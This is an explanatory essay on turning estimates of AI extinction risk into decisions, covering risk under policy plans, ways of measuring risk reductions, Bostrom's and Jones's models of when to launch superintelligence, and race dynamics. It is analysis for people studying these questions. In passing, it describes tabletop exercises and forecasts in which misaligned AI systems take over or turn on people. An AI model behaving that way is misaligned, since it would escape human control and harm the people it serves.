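Defenders of the question proposed two ways to set the level. One is to ask for a policy that would reduce the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war. The other is to ask what would have to happen before preventing extinction from AI was no longer at or near the top of civilisation's priorities. A critic doubted the second version because the largest problems rarely stop being top priorities, even after a good response. Both versions require the conditional probabilities that the original question left out,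 because people have to estimate the risk remaining under a policy before they can say whether that risk is low enough.

### Separate figures for separate plans

Forecasters can also state the risk under each of several plans, so that readers can compare the plans and apply their own standard. One set of plans comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and describes four alternatives that an American president might consider around 2028 or 2029.

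| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets AI companies race each other and China at full speed |
| C | Regulates AI, but slows down by no more than the few months of its lead over China |
| B | Slows down as in Plan C, and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, for instance by sabotage |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to prevent runaway AI progress, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
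| S | Makes a deal to shut AI development down |

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

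These figures don't give an overall probability, but they show that one would reveal little about the plan he prefers. Suppose the average risk across futures without Plan A is 60%. The overall probability would be about 58% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, and 51% if it has a 20% chance. Someone who heard either number would not learn that he recommends a plan with a 15% risk.

The 15% is a judgement, with some support from tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The group has run about 100 exercises, and the ten or so that began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned with human interests, so the results partly reflect what the players already believed.

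The exercises also show that people can carry out the same plan in different ways. In one version, the players limited computing power without making AI research transparent, and made little progress on safety over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. An estimate of the risk under Plan A has to include such failures. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, and the next most likely is that the deal breaks down.

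Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he thinks a complete shutdown probably wouldn't last, and AI progress would resume at full speed when it ended. If he came to believe that countries could keep such agreements for decades, he would have a strong reason to move towards Plan S. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to cheat, he would want something faster.

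A reader of the group's announcement is far more pessimistic about plans that let AI research continue. The reader puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if AI companies keep advancing roughly as they have so far, and doubts that complicated regulation would lower it much. The reader's concern is that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres wouldn't prevent. The reader would therefore restrict the publication of AI research, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish it. Others replied that Plan A would also slow the discovery of better methods, and that such a breakthrough is unlikely without enormous computing power.

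## How much an action reduces the risk

The size of an action's effect is the risk without the action minus the risk with it. People state such effects in several ways and often don't make clear which one they mean. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

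That is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the probability falls by only 0.01 percentage points and the expected number of lives saved is about 800,000.

### Absolute, relative and log-odds reductions

Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points. The relative risk reduction is a quarter, because the project removes 5 of the original 20 points. The reduction can also be measured in log-odds. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), and halving them is a reduction of one bit. Here the odds of catastrophe fall from 20:80 to 15:85, or from 0.25 to about 0.18, which is a reduction of about half a bit.

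If r is the baseline risk and s is the risk with the action, the three measures are:

- absolute reduction: Δ = r − s
- relative reduction: f = (r − s) / r
- log-odds reduction in bits: log₂(r / (1 − r)) − log₂(s / (1 − s))

The same relative or log-odds reduction can remove very different numbers of percentage points, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline risk | Points removed by a relative cut of one tenth | Points removed by halving the odds |
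|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1.0 |

An action that cuts the risk by a fixed fraction removes more percentage points when the baseline risk is higher. An action that halves the odds of catastrophe removes the most, about 17 percentage points, at a baseline of 59%. When the risk is small, halving the odds nearly halves the risk. When catastrophe is almost certain, it nearly doubles the chance of survival, but that chance remains small.

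Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 99% to 90%. Both cuts remove 9 percentage points, so if a future without catastrophe is worth 100 units, each adds 9 units, and a donor should be willing to pay the same for either. Both also divide the odds of catastrophe by 11, a change of about 3.5 bits. In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Harsimony is right that the starting point makes no difference here, but gives the mistaken reason that both cuts multiply the value of the future tenfold.

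### When the baseline drops out

Let L be the loss if a catastrophe happens and C the cost of the action, in the same units. Assume for now that people pay C whatever happens later. Without the action, the expected loss is r·L. With it, the expected loss is (r − Δ)·L, plus the cost C. The action is worth taking if

(r − Δ)·L + C < r·L, which simplifies to Δ·L > C.

The baseline r has dropped out. Anyone who knows how many percentage points an action removes can decide without knowing the overall risk. Someone who knows only the relative reduction f has to multiply it by the baseline to get Δ, so the condition becomes

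f·r·L > C.

Suppose doom would destroy 100 units of value and the action would use up 1 unit. An action that lowers the risk by 2 percentage points is worth taking whenever the baseline risk is at least 2%. An action that lowers the risk by a tenth is worth taking only if the baseline is above 10%. An action that halves the odds is worth taking if the baseline is between about 2% and 99%, so a very optimistic person and a very pessimistic one could both reject it because it would lower the risk too little.

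Whether someone knows Δ or f depends on how the action works. If inspections would catch a fifth of dangerous AI systems however many there are, f is the natural measure, and Ben's high baseline makes inspections more valuable to him than to Anna. But if Ben's baseline is higher only because he worries more about dictators, whom inspections wouldn't stop, then inspections would lower his estimate by as many percentage points as hers.

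The economist Charles Jones uses the same kind of calculation for a single person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American regulators generally value a life at $10 million, so he calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's economic output per person, which is around $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Spending that removed only a fifth of that risk would be worth $20,000 per person, and Jones accepts that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

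The baseline can also matter when Δ is known, because some costs, like those of a ban, arise only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose a measure removes 3 percentage points of risk at any baseline but lowers the value of a future without catastrophe from 100 units to 95. At a baseline of 10%, the measure reduces expected value from 90 to about 88. At 60%, it raises expected value from 40 to about 41. The measure is worth taking only if the baseline is above 43%.

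### Basis points and microdooms

Harsimony knew of no work that estimated how much different projects could reduce the risk, but funders had already discussed what such a reduction would be worth. Linch Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, asked what effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was resilient, and leaned towards paying about $300 million when a grant couldn't wait. Zhang leaned against funding the work immediately at $1 billion but favoured more research on it, and opposed paying far more than $10 billion.

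A price per basis point implies a value for L, because a 100% chance of catastrophe is 10,000 basis points. Someone who would pay at most $100 million per basis point values the loss at $1 trillion. One respondent derived a price of $20 billion from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, which implies a loss of $200 trillion. Others pointed out that the estimate behind that price was deliberately conservative about what money could achieve. Another respondent counted only people alive today and reasoned that if charities can save a life for about $5,000, saving 0.01% of 7 billion people is worth $3.5 billion.

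These answers differ partly because a small group of donors can't afford what the world should be willing to pay. Some may also refer to different time spans. *Thresholds 1* notes that most respondents seem to have meant one basis point over the century, but one respondent also gave a price for lowering each year's risk by one basis point, which adds up to nearly 100 basis points over the century if the yearly risk is small. In September 2022 Zhang described the original figures as off-the-cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them.

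The baseline is still useful when projects are priced per basis point, because no project can remove more risk than there is. Zhang gives the example of asteroids, for which Ord estimated a risk of about one in a million this century. That is a hundredth of a basis point, so even eliminating the risk would be worth only a hundredth of the price of a basis point.

For individual careers, some people use a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make one basis point. Three simple models give different estimates of what one person working on AI safety achieves:

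| Assumption | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| A workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 points of risk, with diminishing returns; 350 people work in the field now | 49 for one extra person |
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 points, with equal returns from each person | 10 for one extra person |
| The present 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of that | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |

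In the model with diminishing returns, the reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the number of people. Every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by about 1.2 points, so each extra person reduces it by less as the field grows. All three models start with a guess about how much the whole workforce reduces the risk, then divide that reduction among its members. If the guess is ten times too high, the estimate for each person will be ten times too high as well.

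People can use microdooms to compare projects even if they disagree about how many people will live in the future. One may expect 10²⁰ future people and another 10⁴⁰, but both can agree that reducing risk by ten microdooms is better than reducing it by five. They still need to agree on how long the danger will last. Two people may agree about a project's effect on risk over the next decade, while one thinks humanity will face similar dangers for many centuries and the other thinks the danger will end soon. The first will expect the project to remove much less of the total risk.

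### Log-odds and "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" measures progress in log-odds because he thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that ordinary percentages would hide any improvement. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, a gain of about one bit, but both figures round to 0%. He jokingly called such gains "dignity" and proposed that people aim for them when survival seems unattainable.

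Bits are useful because they add up. Ten projects that each double the odds of survival would together raise the chance from 0.1% to about 50%. The first doubling would add only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 17, so someone who judged projects only by percentage points might never fund the early ones.

There is also a reason to expect research to produce similar gains in log-odds at different levels of risk. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research exceeds some threshold T, and that this uncertain quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with centre μ and width s. The log-odds of survival, in natural-log units, are then (μ − T)/s. Research that raises μ by a given amount increases the log-odds equally for every value of T. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T can therefore agree on how much progress the research has made.

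They may still disagree about what the progress is worth. Suppose a major discovery lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The reductions are similar in log-odds, at about 1.2 bits and 1 bit, but the optimist's estimate falls by 10 percentage points and the pessimist's by one. If the discovery is valued by itself, the optimist should have been willing to pay ten times as much for it.

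Choosing the plan with the highest average log-odds of survival can also be a mistake. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival. Another gives either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, depending on an unknown fact. The second plan is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds are about two thirds of a bit lower, so someone who maximised that average would choose the first plan. They might also avoid learning useful facts, because learning them could lower the average.

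Defenders reply that log-odds are a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more bets won't stake everything on one slightly favourable bet, because losing would leave nothing to bet with. Likewise, people who expect many more chances to improve humanity's odds can make small gains now, while still aiming to raise the probability of survival in the long term.

### Weighting scenarios by influence

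*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts log-odds for the sake of argument but argues that the talk of dignity is demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing player. The player plans for the possibility of drawing one, because no plan helps otherwise.

The danger is that the player forgets how unlikely the card is. To avoid this, people can estimate how much an action reduces the risk in each scenario, multiply each reduction by the scenario's probability, and add up the results:

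Δ = Σ P(scenario) × Δ in that scenario

In this invented example, a project can achieve a lot only if controlling AI is neither very easy nor nearly hopeless.

| Scenario | Probability | Risk without the project | Reduction | Contribution to the total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is easy | 50% | 2% | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| Control could go either way | 20% | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |
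| Control is nearly hopeless | 30% | 98% | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Overall | 100% | 40.4% | | 2.4 points |

The middle scenario has only a fifth of the probability but provides most of the reduction. Someone who assumed that scenario was true would expect the project to remove 10 points, and might pay four times too much. If the easy and hopeless scenarios swapped probabilities, the overall risk would rise from about 40% to 60%, but the project would still remove 2.4 points.

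Yudkowsky warns in "Death with Dignity" that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has only about a 3% chance of being real. They may also miss evidence that another scenario offers a better opportunity.

The value of preventing a catastrophe can also differ between scenarios, so a full calculation multiplies each scenario's contribution by its loss L. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2035. It tentatively estimates that a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario, largely because power is less likely to end up with very few people. At the top of that range, removing 1 point of takeover risk in the 2035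 scenario is worth as much as removing 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could remove more than 3 points of risk there for each point they could remove in the 2035 scenario.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have enough extra influence in the 2027 scenario. Funders may have more influence in the 2035 scenario, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums.

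### How well people can estimate the effect

The effect of one project may be even harder to estimate than the overall risk. Nobody can run a randomised trial to see whether a project averts an existential catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* considers measuring intermediate results instead, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws, but most projects provide too few cases. A fellowship programme could compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. The paper still expects funders to keep relying on individual judgement for some time. Claire Zabel points out in a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that the estimates also go out of date faster than those for health charities because AI changes so quickly.

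Errors in the baseline can also distort the estimate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. The author later acknowledged the mistake and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. In a calculation that multiplies a relative reduction by the baseline, an error of that size would make the answer 33 times too small.

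But an action's effect on the risk can be easier to judge than the total risk. A funder may have good evidence, for instance, that inspections would catch twice as many dangerous systems as another test at the same price. The funder should still be cautious about the project with the highest estimate, because if all the estimates are rough, the highest is probably an overestimate. Accordingly, Zhang's price of $100 million was for risk reductions based on resilient estimates.

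A more serious possibility is that the action increases the risk. Many people who work on AI safety believe that some respected projects have done so, though they disagree about which. If a career has a 3-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2-in-10,000 chance of causing one, the net reduction is one in 10,000, and a small change in either estimate could turn it into an increase. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* advises people not to enter the field unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it. That is good advice for choosing a project, because people can check a specific account of the harm. Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms reduces its expected effect but doesn't by itself make it zero.

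People can also count the same reduction twice. Suppose a law would reduce the risk by 2 points, and it will pass only if both a researcher and a campaigner work on it. Each can truthfully say that the risk would be 2 points higher without them, but together they remove only 2 points. When deciding whether to take part, each should count the difference they would make given what the other will do. A funder deciding whether to pay for both should count the 2 points once.

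A related mistake is to assume that adding a researcher would reduce the risk by as much as existing researchers do on average. Suppose the risk is 10% with a field of 100 researchers and would be 20% without them. Each researcher removes 0.1 percentage points on average, but one more might remove less because earlier researchers may already have taken the best opportunities.

### Pascal's mugging

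Even someone who trusts the estimate may think that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to be worth acting on. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, and most people would refuse even if the promised benefit were so large that handing over the wallet had a positive expected value.

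Whether an action is worth taking depends on Δ, how much it reduces the risk, and Δ can be small even when the baseline risk r is large. So when critics compare AI safety to a Pascal's mugging, it isn't enough to answer, as supporters sometimes do, that p(doom) is high. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) gives an example. God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to make sure it lands on heaven if you hand over your wallet. The baseline risk of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet makes a difference is still minute.

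Thornley nevertheless thinks one person has a high enough chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. A reader of his post is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the most important decisions, and can influence someone who influences them. This is a good reason to think the reader's chance is better than the stranger's, but it doesn't show how much better.

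A high p(doom) is a more reasonable basis for deciding what a government should do than for choosing a career. One commenter points out that people in policy debates usually assume society could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a high baseline leaves room for a large Δ. An individual can't assume that their own career would reduce the risk that much.

Another reply is that small effects add up. The 1,000 engineers could together change the risk by 10 percentage points, so it would be strange for all of them to refuse because each contribution is tiny. But this only holds if the contributions have some effect. If the stranger in the thought experiment is lying, handing over a thousand wallets achieves no more than handing over one. Similarly, adding people to an approach to AI safety won't help if the whole approach is mistaken.

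In other kinds of safety work, people take precautions even when each one is very unlikely to prevent a disaster. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of pilots who practise for emergencies they will probably never face. Building collapses are also very rare, perhaps one for every million years of a building's use, and a single careful inspection seldom prevents one, but people still think inspections are worthwhile. Engineers can study past collapses to learn which precautions work, though, while people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no past AI catastrophes to study.

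## Whether to build, wait or race

Knowing how many percentage points a safety project takes off the risk of catastrophe can be enough to judge it. Deciding whether to build superintelligence also requires knowing the level of risk, because people would enjoy the benefits only if the system didn't cause a catastrophe. The relevant level is the risk if someone builds the system at a given time, not the overall probability of doom.

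### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people alive today should accept if they want to live as long as possible. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

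(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which simplifies to x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

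x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If a year of life after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the cut-off rises from 97% to nearly 99% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

Anna puts the risk at 10% and Ben puts it at 60%. Both would launch if they expected 1,400 years of life, but if they expected 60 years of ordinary quality, only Anna would. So whether their disagreement about the danger affects their decisions depends on what they think medicine could achieve.

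Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an operation that a healthy person should refuse. But a patient can also wait for a safer operation.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting.

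Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 2.5% of people die each year and lose their chance at a very long life. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. The people who die lose a chance of about 50%, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, waiting a year lowers it by only 2 points, and the loss is 2.5% of an 80% chance, which is also 2 points. Below roughly that level of risk, people lose more by waiting than they gain.

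For an exact answer, let p₀ be the risk of launching today, g the share of the risk that research removes each year, and r = −ln(1 − g). The best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The initial risk affects only how long it takes to reach this threshold, not the threshold itself.

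| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
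| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The delays are Bostrom's, with one correction. He gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who reran the model commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the delay should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, waiting the first year removes only half a point of risk but does harm equivalent to more than a point, so people should launch now. If the risk falls by 99% a year, almost none is left after one year, and there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delays make sense between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly. A 50% risk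 estimate alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to launch today or in nine years.

The best delay also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before raises the best delay from 14 years to 76. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to 27 years. These assumptions matter much less when safety improves quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the same changes leave the best delay between three and four years.

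People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula gives a threshold of about 65% for someone with five years to live and 13% for someone with sixty. Bostrom therefore expects old, sick and poor people to gain most from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best delay.

Progress is unlikely to be as steady as this model assumes. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers first have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. The easiest improvements would run out within months or a few years. A short pause once developers have such a system would therefore remove more risk than one of the same length today. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying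 it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models developers who test the system repeatedly during the pause. They do better if they launch early when it keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing than if they fix a launch date in advance. The tests he imagines usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can often identify an extremely dangerous system. Even rough information about the level of risk can therefore improve the decision.

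### Counting future generations

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he left the analysis for future generations to later work. An earlier model, published by Binder in 2021, gives a simple rule for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive. For that person, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. Deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, since the descendants of those who die can still benefit.

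Binder's rule is to launch when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly background risk. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. When the AI risk is 20%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a proportional gain of 2.5%, far more than 0.1%, so people should wait. The two are equal when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which would take about 29 years, whereas the best delay in Bostrom's model is about eight months.

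The rule doesn't always require so much caution. If the background risk were 1% a year, the threshold would be about 9%. A government that fears its own destruction in a war might use a background risk that high even if the danger to humanity is much lower. If new safety techniques then cut the risk of launching from 15% to 7%, this government would launch, although humanity would be better off waiting.

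Even a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's result. The reader who corrected the table also calculated how long people could wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they could extend the delay before launch from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's table would be at least four years.

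### Objections to Bostrom's framework

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and to measuring people's interests by the length and quality of their lives. He expects that most people, if asked, would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

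Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The paper suggests that people should hurry, but Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

Other critics argued with Bostrom in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view he analysed could be one part of a more plausible morality, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies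 out. The critic's argument is stronger, because the calculation above shows that a modest concern for later generations can postpone the launch by a decade.

Another objection starts from footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says P(doom) can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Either way, average life expectancy is 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly better than 40. Yet hardly anyone would approve of killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The critic adds that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could at least have descendants, so anyone who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

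Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are equal, and that some people care about how equal the outcomes are. This weakens the critic's last step, because the gamble needn't be worse if the killing is horrible mainly because someone deliberately kills billions of people. But the objection shows that even people who agree with every number behind the 97% cut-off can't read it as the risk they should accept.

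Some of the numbers are also doubtful. The model assumes everyone would get a longer life, but one commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get the treatment. That would add less than five hours to average life expectancy, lowering the cut-off from 97% to about one in 80,000. Another commenter worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the cut-off would be about 49%.

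Several readers objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agrees that this would favour waiting. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, he says, even a 50-year delay might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to live to see the end of the delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers can't use his tables to work out how much the possibility should change their minds.

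If the model's assumptions hold, a planned three-year wait gets a year shorter each year because safety research keeps lowering the risk. People launch when the risk reaches the threshold. One reader worried that people would instead calculate a new three-year wait every year and never launch. This worry is more realistic for institutions, because each new set of leaders may find its own reasons for delay.

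### Economic growth against extinction

People might accept a risk for greater wealth as well as for longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it much richer but could kill everyone. In his simple model, the AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has gained.

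In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction a year, running it for another year costs 1% of six years' consumption, which is 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should continue. At a 2% risk, the cost is 12% and they should switch the AI off immediately. In general, they should continue as long as

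v < g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

As people get richer, v rises, because they value another television less and another year of life more. At a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
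|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, a society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year and not at all if it is 2%, so Harsimony's claim that precision hardly matters would be badly wrong for this decision. But the total risk people should accept also falls from 33% to 4% when γ rises from 1 to 2, even though the AI is just as dangerous.

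When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth has limited value. For γ = 2, if life today is worth 6 units, a life of unlimited consumption is worth at most 7, so a person should accept no more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction in a single gamble for such a life. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk than rich people.

The main exception is AI that also lowers death rates, because more years of life don't lose value the way more consumption does, and dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI. Jones finds that if AI could halve death rates, even people with γ = 3 should accept an extinction risk of around 25%, which brings his result much closer to Bostrom's.

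Jones chose the yearly risks for illustration. His model also assumes that growth stops when people switch the AI off, which makes stopping look less attractive than it would if growth continued. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include economic growth without AI and safety progress during a pause.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for a great prize, such as answers to humanity's deepest questions. A comment on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* says the paper calculates this parameter under different assumptions. Someone deciding whether to build needs to compare their Faust parameter, which reflects their values, with the risk of building, which is a fact about the technology. Two people who both put that risk at 10% should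 choose differently if one would accept at most 2% and the other up to 30%.

Some people's limits are far lower. In the discussion of *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, a supporter of a pause considers a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each new model, but notes that it might take several models before AI could help with problems such as climate change and nuclear war. Ten models at that level would carry a total risk of about 0.1%. A limit for each model can therefore allow a much higher risk from the technology as a whole, which also matters for the release thresholds that companies and governments set.

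### When a rival might get there first

All these models assume that someone can choose when the whole world launches. In *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model*, harsimony calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". A country or company with rivals has to weigh the risk of an accident if it rushes against the harm it expects if it takes its time and a rival wins.

Suppose a country will certainly build superintelligence first if it races, but its system will then cause a catastrophe with probability a. If it works carefully, its own accident risk is only s, but a rival wins with probability q. The rival rushes, so its accident risk is also a. If the rival wins without an accident, the future loses a share d of its value because the rival governs badly. Racing is the better choice if

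q × d × (1 − a) > (1 − q) × (a − s).

The left side is the expected harm from a rival that wins and keeps control of its system. The right side is the accident risk the country would avoid by being careful in the cases where it still wins.

Suppose a safe future that the country shapes itself is worth 100 units, and the rival's victory would reduce the future's value by a fifth. Suppose also that developing AI carefully halves the accident risk but gives the rival a 50% chance of winning.

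| Accident risk when rushing | Value of racing | Value of being careful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 83.5 |
| 29% | 71 | 71 |
| 50% | 50 | 57.5 |

The country should race if the accident risk is below about 29% and be careful if it is higher. This break-even point falls to 9% if the rival's victory would reduce the future's value by only a twentieth, and rises to 50% if it would reduce it by half. Putera's invented thresholds of 2% and 10% would need an argument of this kind to support them. Two officials who agree that the accident risk is 20% may disagree about racing because they have different opinions of the rival.

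The chance that the rival wins matters just as much. If the rival is certain to win whenever the country is careful, being careful prevents no accidents, and racing is better at every accident risk below 100%. If the rival would slow down too, and so gain no advantage from the country's care, the country should be careful at any level of risk.

This reasoning can lead both sides to race. If they are evenly matched and both rush, each has the same chance of winning as if both were careful, but the accident risk is twice as high. Each would prefer that both slow down, but may still rush because it doesn't trust the other. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a similar game to explain why the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that people delay when the outcome is extremely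 uncertain, but fear that a rival will move first can outweigh the reasons to wait.

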